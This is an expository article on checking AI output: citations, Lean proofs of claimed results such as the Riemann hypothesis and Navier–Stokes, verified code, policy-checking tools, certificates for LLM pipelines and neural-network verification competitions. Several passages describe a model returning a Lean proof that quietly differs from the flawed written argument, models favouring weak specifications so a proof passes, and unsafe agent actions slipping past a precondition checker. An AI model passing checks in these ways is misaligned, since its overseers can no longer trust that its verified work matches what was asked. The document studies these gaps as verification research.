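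Trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with both colours. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, trust must have been close to the baseline with both colours and about a third of a point below it with orange alone. This casts doubt on Li and Aral's statement that both versions lowered trust.

Lower trust may have been appropriate, since the orange claims conflicted with other evidence. But participants rated whole answers, so the experiment can't show whether they doubted the orange claims specifically. They also spent about five seconds less on each question than the baseline group. The highlighted answers had no links, so participants couldn't open a source to investigate an orange claim.

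### Authority or a few careful readers

These results may mean that citations mainly make answers seem authoritative. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) found that users treated citations as quick signs that an answer was true and didn't investigate further. If so, adding citations to an unreliable system could do harm, because readers would trust it more without catching more of its mistakes.

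The opposing view is that most readers don't need to check. Few people follow the footnotes in a history book, but the footnotes let a reviewer expose a false claim on everyone's behalf. If each reader has a probability *c* of checking a citation, the chance that at least one of *n* independent readers checks it is

1 − (1 − *c*)ⁿ

If each reader has a 1% chance of checking a citation (*c* = 1%), at least one of 500 readers will almost certainly check it, and the chance that at least one of 100 will is 63%. But most chatbot answers have only one reader. If five people on the council read the footbridge answer, the chance that any of them checks the citation is about 5%. A reader who finds a mistake must also be able to correct it for the others, which a private chat doesn't allow.

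Automated tools can check every citation regardless of how many people read the answer. The Lancet audit and the link checker built by Rao and colleagues both needed references to test. But finding a faulty citation helps only if somebody acts on it, and publishers of the papers in the Lancet audit had rarely done so.

When someone reads a chatbot's answer alone, the evidence suggests that citations mainly make the answer seem more authoritative, though the measured gains in trust are modest. The argument that citations help because a few careful readers check them is much stronger when an answer goes to an editor, a colleague or a checking program before anyone acts on it. Citations are therefore worth having, but a company shouldn't count them as a safeguard unless it can say who or what checks them.

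### Displays that make checking easier

Showing the relevant quotation beside a claim saves the reader from searching a long document. Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, shows supporting excerpts from a paper when the reader clicks on its citation. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, found that the rate of clicking on this evidence rose by 27% between a user's first and fourth queries. This relative increase doesn't show that checking was common, and people who return for a fourth query may be unusually diligent. Ouyang and Narechania's students hovered more often than they clicked, which suggests that people prefer evidence they can see without leaving the answer.

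It is less clear that such displays improve decisions. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows the evidence for each claim in answers about scholarly papers. In a comparison with 26 participants, the interface lowered trust in the model but did not significantly change how much participants relied on its answers. The test was small, and some participants had little time to edit what the model had written. Still, measuring trust alone would not have shown whether participants' behaviour changed.

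Putting warnings only on weak claims directs attention to where checking is most useful, and Li and Aral's results suggest that readers notice these warnings. Marking strong claims in green as well may cancel much of the effect. But if only weak claims are marked, readers may assume that every unmarked claim has passed a check. A display should therefore distinguish "checked and supported" from "not checked", and each warning should link to the evidence behind it.

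In high-stakes work, an organisation can require people to check AI output. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted fictitious legal authorities generated by AI. A rule requiring someone to open every cited case before filing would have caught the fictitious ones. Biswas and Lin cite earlier research suggesting that making people think before they accept an AI's advice can reduce overreliance but takes more effort.

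That drawback is a reason to limit required checks to the claims on which a decision depends. For the footbridge, these would include the deck's capacity and dimensions, but not the bridge's history. People can easily tick a box labelled "I have checked the source" without opening the source. The council could instead ask an engineer to record the page number, the inspection date and any conditions attached to the 180-kilonewton figure. The engineer can find these details only by opening the report.

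## Formal proofs of a model's code and mathematics

An engineer who reads an inspection report still relies on the inspector's work. Mathematics and computer programs allow a stricter check, because people can write a claim and its proof in a form that a proof assistant can check step by step. If every step passes, readers can trust the result without trusting the model that wrote the proof.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

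Much recent work with AI uses a proof assistant called Lean, which is also a programming language. This short Lean theorem states that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines contain the statement that if *a* and *b* are each twice some number, then *a* + *b* is also twice some number. The last three lines contain the proof, where *k* is half of *a*, *m* is half of *b*, and *k* + *m* is the proposed half of *a* + *b*. The command `omega`, a procedure for simple arithmetic, proves the remaining step, that 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*).

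Lean expands this text into a full record of the logical steps and passes it to the kernel, a small program that accepts the record only if every step follows fixed rules. `omega` is much more complicated than those rules, but a bug in it can't get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel would reject the bad step. Similarly, a language model can make thousands of wrong attempts without affecting the result, as long as the kernel accepts only valid proofs.

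### What readers still have to trust

Readers of a Lean proof still have to trust the kernel, the axioms, the definitions and the statement of the theorem. The recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how people can check each of these. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026 after working on it with Claude. It is 17 million lines long, and Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet fully understand it, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. The day after its release, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct.

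A kernel could have a bug, so it is safer to check a proof with several. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran the proof through checkers written by different people. nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. con-leche took just over three minutes on 64, and it comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. Older versions of two checkers neither accepted nor rejected the proof because they didn't support one of its features. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had helped write the proof. This connection matters little, because he published the files and instructions, and dozens of other people have compiled the proof themselves.

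An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. An author could add an axiom that makes the theorem trivial, or write `sorry`, which tells Lean to accept a gap. A one-line command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Alpöge's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which most of Mathlib also relies on.

Definitions are harder to check, because a formal term can differ from the ordinary one. For example, every Lean function has to return a value for every input, so Mathlib defines 1/0 as 0. The zeta function ordinarily has no value at 1, but Lean has to give it one, so Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis excludes that input. The statement is that if zeta is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that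 added this statement to Mathlib. The project also proved Dirichlet's theorem, a classical result about primes, which is some evidence that its definitions work as intended.

The last risk is that the file proves a different theorem. According to a discussion in the Lean community's chat archive, one standard reply to bad submissions is that the author has changed the statement. For the Riemann proof, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Mathlib contained the statement before the proof existed, so nobody could have written it to suit the proof.

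The Lean and Mathlib communities describe confirming that the formal statement matches the real problem, although Hindustan Times reported that nobody outside Alpöge's team had done so. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had bugs at once. But a bad definition in Mathlib would also make it wrong, although that seems very unlikely for definitions that number theorists have studied and used.

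The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing isn't evidence against the proof.

### From olympiad problems to hundreds of manuscripts

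In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof proved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, after people translated the problems into Lean by hand. It had learned by attempting millions of formal problems and training on the proofs that Lean accepted. Most of those problems were machine translations, but translation errors did little harm in training because AlphaProof could still learn from a valid proof of the wrong statement. In 2025, ByteDance's Seed-Prover and Harmonic's Aristotle each produced Lean proofs for five of the six problems. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also solved five that year, but they wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, which people had to mark.

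OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, all from an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If "main results" means the 372 families, that is about 156. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI promised more Lean proofs later and acknowledged that results without one could contain errors.

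A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two, and it revised 14 more. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* attributes this account to Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers. Understanding AI later put the release at 706 results, which could reflect further withdrawals or a different way of counting. The three withdrawals don't give an error rate, because nobody could have reviewed all the manuscripts in a day.

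There is little outside confirmation of OpenAI's results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that OpenAI's new advisory group of mathematicians confirmed them. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that the group had not endorsed them and had only described the batch as including solutions to "hundreds" of open questions. The second account is more believable because there was so much to read. It also reports that mathematicians had not yet confirmed the most famous claims, such as a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science.

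OpenAI's model produced an argument that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis implies this, so Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis settles the statement, but it doesn't show that the model's argument works.

A Lean proof also can't show how a result was produced. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In remarks to Scientific American quoted by Engadget, Sutherland said people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results.

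### The Navier–Stokes claim

The best-known claim from OpenAI's model concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced that this can happen. About 10,000 agents working at once found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours on the Lean version.

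Clay offers its prize for a proof of any one of four statements, labelled A to D. Under A and B, a fluid with no outside force on it always stays smooth. Under C and D, a flow can break down, and a smooth outside force is allowed. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. In its proof, the fluid starts at rest and a force acts on it, so the result would meet Clay's wording but leave open what happens without a force.

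The Lean proof removes the need to take OpenAI's word for the mathematics, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* says, but only after somebody outside the company has checked that the formal statement matches Clay's. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) found no announcement of such a check by 20 September, although one researcher had reported rebuilding the proof and auditing its axioms. A checker could compare OpenAI's statement with Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, which gives separately written Lean versions of all four statements.

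Mathematicians nevertheless believe the proof is technically correct, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), but they complain that the 166-page manuscript is very hard to learn from. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed the stronger result, a breakdown with no outside force. Their 79-page paper depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released, according to Hindustan Times. A second Hindustan Times article, *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, says that nobody outside the team had checked the claim. So the forced case is probably settled, but the unforced case is a serious claim that still awaits review.

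### When the Lean proof differs from the paper

A valid Lean proof of a theorem doesn't show that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed this by giving GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0, but the expression equals 1 there. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Anyone who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

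This happens because a model whose goal is a proof that compiles starts from a correct formal statement and a written proof, drafts a Lean version, and revises it until Lean accepts it. No step compares the reasoning in the final version with the reasoning in the written proof. If the written proof is wrong, the model can succeed only by finding a different proof.

Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and described two mismatches in detail. In one, the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, but the closest Lean theorem needs five, which makes it a weaker result. In the other, the Lean code proves a different bound on the pressure by a different method. They used GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies and also worked through both versions by hand.

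Neither mismatch makes the main theorem doubtful. A weaker lemma is fine if it is strong enough for the final proof. Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the paper is correct, but argue that it needs the same peer review as any other. The difference between the paper and the Lean code matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative bound, which Lean never checked. OpenAI's repository describes the code as formalising "the results presented" in the paper, which readers could easily take to include every lemma.

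### A specification that is too weak

Programs raise the same problem in a more practical form, because a specification for a program is rarely as well studied as the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose the council wants a program that puts its closure dates, written as day numbers, in order. Someone specifies that the output must be in ascending order. This program meets the specification:

```
def badSort (days : List Nat) : List Nat := []

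theorem badSort_ordered (days : List Nat) :
    (badSort days).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. The theorem is that no number in the output is larger than any number after it. An empty list has no numbers to compare, so the theorem is true and Lean correctly accepts the proof.

The repair is to require that the output also be a rearrangement of the input, which Lean calls a permutation:

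```
def SortsCorrectly (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ days, (f days).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (f days).Perm days
```

`badSort` now fails the specification on any list that isn't empty. If the repair had required only the same distinct numbers, a program could still turn 3, 3, 1 into 1, 3 and lose a closure. The repaired specification sets no limit on running time, so a program that tries every possible order until it finds the right one would satisfy it.

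It is much easier to prove that a program meets a weak specification than a strong one, so a model under pressure to produce a proof may use the weak one. It is therefore safer if the model that writes the program doesn't also have final approval of the specification.

### How often models write verified code

Three benchmarks from 2025 measured how well models could write programs with proofs. In one of them, *A Benchmark for Vericoding* by Bursuc and colleagues, models were given specifications and had to write both the code and the proof. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for Rust) and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass most of the reasoning to an automatic solver, while in Lean the author has to write more of the proof. The problems also differed between the languages, so the gaps in success rate can't be attributed to the languages alone.

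In the other two benchmarks, models also had to write the specification. The best model on VERINA, a set of 189 Lean tasks from Ye and colleagues, was OpenAI's o4-mini. With one attempt per task, it wrote correct programs 61.4% of the time, correct specifications 51.0% of the time and successful proofs only 3.6% of the time. Its other specifications allowed wrong programs, ruled out correct ones or were unusable for another reason. CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean tasks from Thakur and colleagues, is designed to prevent specifications that are trivial or copy the program. Models had to write a specification equivalent to a hidden reference, then a program with a proof. No model completed more than one task.

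The proof rates are surely out of date. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and systems that can help write 17 million lines of valid Lean would presumably do far better on exercises of this kind. Specifications may not have improved as much. Lean can check a proof immediately, so a model can keep trying when one fails, but there is no equivalent check that a specification matches what the user wanted.

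Outside the benchmarks, proofs already cover some software that people use. Lean's news page lists a July 2026 report from Microsoft Research on verifying the algorithms in SymCrypt, the company's cryptographic library. Cryptography suits the method because published standards define exactly what the code should compute, whereas the council's scheduling program has no such standard.

### Translating ordinary language into formal statements

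Autoformalisation is the translation of ordinary language into a formal one, and researchers measure its fidelity in several ways. The easiest is to check whether the result compiles, but `badSort` and its theorem compile too. Test cases are a better check. For example, a specification for sorting should accept 1, 2, 3 as the output for 3, 1, 2 and reject an empty list. But a specification can pass every test and still fail on a case nobody thought of. CLEVER is stricter and requires a proof that the model's specification is equivalent to a reference. Someone has to write that reference, though, and if they misread the task, an equivalent specification will contain the same mistake.

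Another method is to translate the formal statement back into ordinary language so that a person can compare it with the original. Bastounis and colleagues object that the back-translation may be unfaithful. If a model drops a condition when translating into Lean, then restores it when translating back because the sentence sounds odd without it, the two English versions will match even though the formal statement lacks the condition. Experts can avoid this problem by reading the formal statement directly, which is feasible when the statement is short, even if the proof is long.

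No proof can certify the translation of a user's sentence into a formal statement, because a proof connects one formal statement to another and the user's sentence isn't formal. Suppose the council says that no closure may fall on a market day, and a model writes a rule that excludes Thursdays. To prove the rule faithful, somebody would need a formal account of what the council meant by "market day", including what happens when a holiday moves the market to Wednesday. That account would be another translation, which no proof could certify either.

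Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem in every case. The result rules out a perfect translator for all texts, but it doesn't make a particular translation doubtful, since one sentence about zeta can be checked without an algorithm that works for every text.

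### Checking answers against written rules

Amazon sells a service that applies this kind of logic to questions about policy. Its Automated Reasoning checks, part of the Bedrock platform for AI applications, became generally available in 2025. They work roughly as follows:

1. A customer uploads a document, such as a leave policy, and a language model turns it into variables and logical rules.
2. The customer reviews the rules and tests them on examples.
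3. When a chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and answer into values for the variables.
4. A solver, which is a program that works out what follows from a set of rules, determines whether the answer must be true, must be false or depends on something that nobody stated.

Suppose the council's policy says that a closure of more than three days needs two weeks' notice except in an emergency. A resident asks about a four-day closure with ten days' notice, and the chatbot says it is allowed. The solver can't confirm this because the answer depends on whether there is an emergency, and it can identify that as the missing fact. A model acting as judge might well have missed the exception.

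Amazon advertises "up to 99%" verification accuracy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a 2025 paper by Bayless and colleagues at Amazon, reports soundness above 99% on its benchmarks, meaning the system very rarely approved a statement that the policy didn't support. Where correctness matters most, the system translates each statement several times and compares the results. The soundness figure is a measured rate, because the proof covers only the solver's step from rules and values to a verdict. If the model records a five-day closure as three days, the solver will reason correctly from the wrong number. A buyer should also ask how many correct answers the system fails to confirm.

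The method still suits policies much better than open questions. The leave rules a company writes down are correct by definition if the company adopts them, but a company can't make it true that a corroded deck will hold 180 kilonewtons by adopting a rule that says so.

### Certificates for individual answers

Koomullil's *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes attaching a machine-checked certificate to each answer in high-stakes uses such as medicine and law. The certificates cover the ordinary computations around the network, such as the rule for deciding whether to release an answer, but not the network itself.

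One kind of certificate deals with conflicting evidence. In Koomullil's example, a medical system splits its recommendation into claims and reports 95% support. One claim is that the patient's kidney function is within the range for the drug, but the retrieved official label contradicts it. A score that counts only support doesn't show this contradiction. The proposed system labels each claim as supported, contradicted, both or neither, and blocks the answer if the total weight of claims with evidence against them exceeds a limit. A Lean proof shows that the system will block every answer over this limit.

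That proof takes the labels as given. A model still splits the answer into claims and decides whether each passage supports or contradicts a claim, so the proof guarantees only that the system adds up the verdicts correctly and follows its own rule. Koomullil lists the judgments by models or people that each certificate assumes. For the footbridge, a certificate could establish that the model labelled no retrieved passage as contradicting the figure of 180 kilonewtons, but the answer would also pass if every retrieved document repeated the same outdated figure.

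In a test on HotpotQA questions, which require combining several Wikipedia passages, the gate caught all the contradictions Koomullil had planted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of good answers. A simpler method based on text similarity wrongly blocked 26.6% of them when set to catch every contradiction. These results come from the fifth version of the test plan, after the hypotheses had been revised, so they need repeating on new data. Planted contradictions may also be easier to spot than natural ones.

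A second kind of certificate covers actions by AI agents, such as deleting a file. The model proposes an action, and a small checked program allows it only if the stated preconditions hold. In a controlled test, this blocked 67% of the unsafe actions Koomullil had introduced, short of the 95% target. A list of forbidden patterns blocked 28%. The actions that got through also had valid proofs, but the preconditions didn't cover what made those actions dangerous. Koomullil points out that the log can be used to identify the missing preconditions, but this is much less useful after a failure in a hospital than after one in a test.

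The paper also describes a "Universal Assurance Card" that would combine the certificates for an answer into one record with a verdict such as "certified" or "abstain". At publication the card had been designed but was not yet part of the compiled code, and the two worked examples used invented numbers. The certificates establish only that the computations followed their specifications, taking the models' outputs as given, but a reader would probably take "certified" to mean that the answer was true.

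## Formal verification of neural networks

Other researchers try to prove properties of the network itself, which Koomullil's certificates don't cover. A proof covers every input in a stated region, including inputs nobody has tested, but most of the networks studied are far smaller than a modern language model.

### The question a verifier answers

A neural network is a function *f* that turns one list of numbers into another. A verifier takes the network, a region *X* of possible inputs and a property of the output, and tries to prove that

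for every *x* in *X*, *f*(*x*) has the property

In practice, verifiers look for a counterexample, an input that makes the network violate the property being checked, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. If the verifier shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property. If it finds one, the user gets a specific case in which the network fails.

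The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace its very large table of advice. Each network has about 13,000 parameters and takes as input the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It returns a score for each of five possible pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or "strong left", and the system follows the advice with the lowest score.

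One property is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Testing can't establish this, because even 100 values for each of the five inputs would give ten billion combinations, and the network could still fail on inputs between the tested values.

For image classifiers, the property usually verified is local robustness, which means that the network gives the same label to every image within a small distance of a given image. The label can still be wrong, and the proof applies only to the given image and others within that distance.

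### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network with two of these units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

Both inputs can be anything from 0 to 1, and the property to prove is that y is never negative.

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, tracks only the lowest and highest value at each point. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting h₂ from h₁ gives a range for y of −1 to 2, which includes negative numbers, so the method can't prove the property.

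The range is too wide because y = −1 would require both h₁ = 0, which needs both inputs to be 0, and h₂ = 1, which needs x₁ = 1. Interval arithmetic doesn't record that both units depend on the same inputs. This error can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

Splitting the problem into two cases removes the error:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.
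- If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ = 0, so y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at least 0.

These cases cover every input, so y is never negative. Within each case the network is a linear formula, because the split fixes whether the second unit is on or off. The first unit needed no split, since its input is never negative.

### Why the number of cases grows so quickly

A unit is undecided if it is on for some inputs in the region and off for others. The example has one undecided unit and two cases. With *n* undecided units there can be up to 2ⁿ cases, or about a million for 20 units. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so there could be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰. The actual number is usually much smaller, because many units stay on or stay off throughout the region and many combinations can't occur.

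No known method avoids this growth for every network. The 2017 paper that introduced the Reluplex verifier proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the proof translates 3-SAT, a classic logic problem, into a question about a network.

A 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "*a* or not *b* or *c*". If 1 means true and 0 means false, the unit ReLU(*b* − *a* − *c*) outputs 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. A network can add up these outputs to count the failed clauses, using a few more units to rule out inputs between 0 and 1. Some input then makes the count zero exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

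This result is about the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier. In the 2026 verification competition, four tools solved all 100 networks made from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables.

### Linear bounds and branch-and-bound

The most successful verifier, α,β-CROWN, avoids most of the case splitting by using better bounds than interval arithmetic. It builds on a method called CROWN, which encloses each undecided unit between two straight lines. If the unit's input *z* lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, then

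λ*z* ≤ ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*)

where λ can be any number from 0 to 1. Because these lines are formulas in *z*, they preserve the connection between units that share inputs.

In the small network, *l* = −1 and *u* = 1, so h₂ is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Substituting this into y gives

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1/2

which is never below −1/2. This is closer to the true minimum of 0 than the −1 from interval arithmetic, but it still doesn't prove the property.

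α,β-CROWN proceeds in steps:

1. It computes linear bounds for the whole region and stops if they prove the property.
2. It adjusts the slope λ separately for each undecided unit to tighten the bounds. These adjustable slopes are the α in the name.
3. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem, for example by treating one unit as on in one half and off in the other, and computes new bounds for each half.
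4. It repeats this until it has proved every part, found a counterexample or run out of time.

Adjusting λ doesn't help in the small network, because the lower bound on y uses the upper line for h₂, which is fixed. One split does prove the property.

β lets the verifier use the condition that defines each half. Suppose the verifier needs to show that 3x₁ − x₂ is never negative in the half where x₁ ≥ x₂. Over all inputs from 0 to 1, the minimum is −1. But x₁ − x₂ is never negative in this half, so subtracting any positive multiple of it from 3x₁ − x₂ gives a valid lower bound. Subtracting it once leaves 2x₁, which is at least 0. β is the multiplier, and the verifier searches for the value that gives the highest lower bound.

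Steps 1 and 2 are sound, meaning they never prove a false property, but incomplete, meaning they may give no answer. With unlimited time, the splitting in steps 3 and 4 would settle every verification question about a ReLU network.

A graphics processor can bound thousands of parts at once, which makes its memory a bottleneck. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 units. Its weights took about 4 gigabytes of memory, but verifying a batch of inputs took nearly 27. Dividing both the weights and the bound calculations between two processors halved the memory needed on each. But in deeper networks, this method fell back on interval arithmetic for some layers, and the bounds became much looser. A second method divided only the weights and gave exactly the same bounds as a single processor, but it reduced peak memory by only 34% to 39%.

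### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared verifiers in the VNN-COMP competition every year since 2020. In July 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools, up from the seven ranked in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

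Each question consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, got nothing if it failed to answer, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers scaled the points so that the best tool on each set of questions scored 100.

α,β-CROWN won, as it had every year since 2021. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on some of the sets.

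| Question set | Parameters per network | Input numbers | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
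| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The ACAS Xu benchmark has become much easier to solve. Verification originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some questions went unanswered. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 questions within the limit of about two minutes per question, and α,β-CROWN often took only about two seconds. Solving a question can mean proving or disproving a property of the network, and a quarter of these properties were false.

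The overall figure of 94% makes verification look easier than it is. Nearly a third of the questions came from safeNLP, which uses tiny networks, and α,β-CROWN solved 91% of the rest. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that looks for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds without splitting, solved 46% of all the questions.

One set came from the aerospace company Collins, which supplied three networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. Collins describes them as a realistic use for future avionics. Some of the properties require the estimate to move in the right direction when certain inputs change. Seven tools solved all 62 questions, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples.

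### Why size is a poor guide to difficulty

The verification tool α,β-CROWN solved every question about VGG16, an image classifier and the largest network in the competition. There were only 18 questions, each about a particular image. Some allowed changes to a single pixel and others to all 150,528 input numbers. This doesn't show that the tool could prove a general property of VGG16, such as that it recognises every dog.

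The vision transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 questions about them unsolved. Transformers, also the basis of modern language models, use an operation called attention, which multiplies together quantities that all depend on the input. Straight lines enclose these products less tightly than they enclose a ReLU unit. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this set, had made the models easier to verify by giving them only two or three layers and a different form of normalisation. The questions allowed each colour value to change by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image.

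The α,β-CROWN team had removed the easy cases from this set, along with nearly all the images for which an attack could find a counterexample. The 61.5% solved is therefore not the share of all images for which a proof is possible.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this lowers their accuracy. One set in the competition used networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One network, trained for changes of up to 2/255 per colour value, classified about 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% were both classified correctly and robust to such changes. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary classifiers score well above 90% on CIFAR-10. Verification was slow even for networks trained this way. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image,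 α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 questions, and on 14% for the hardest network.

### Mistakes by the verifiers

A proof in Lean comes with a record that a small kernel can check. VNN-COMP doesn't yet require such a record when a tool reports that a property holds, so a bug in the tool can produce a false result. A counterexample is much easier to check, because the organisers can run the network on it.

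When two tools disagree, the organisers accept the counterexample if it works and otherwise accept the proof. A false proof may therefore go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN, and Ladner and colleagues gave it full marks. But a program that always answered "the property holds" would probably have scored the same, because this set contained so few known counterexamples. ACT also received ten penalties on other sets, although some of these may have been for invalid counterexamples. Its vision-transformer result is therefore weak evidence that verifiers can handle transformers.

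Another tool, SobolBox, searches selected inputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that this method isn't sound, but the tool earned full marks on two sets, including one in which 59 of the 60 properties were true.

Some benchmark sets test soundness. SoundnessBench contains deliberately hidden counterexamples. On its 60 questions, NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025, received eight penalties, and α,β-CROWN received one. Vibecheck, which took second place overall, received no penalties in the main track. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8. Competition results can't establish that a program has no bugs. Ladner and colleagues say that a longer-term goal is to require tools to supply proofs that others can check.

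### Real numbers and floating-point hardware

Even a correct proof may not apply to the network as it runs. Most verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, but computers round the result of each operation to a floating-point number, which has a limited number of digits. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. In the standard 64-bit format, a computer working from left to right can return 0, because it can't store 2⁵³ + 1 exactly. If the order is changed to 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, it returns 1.

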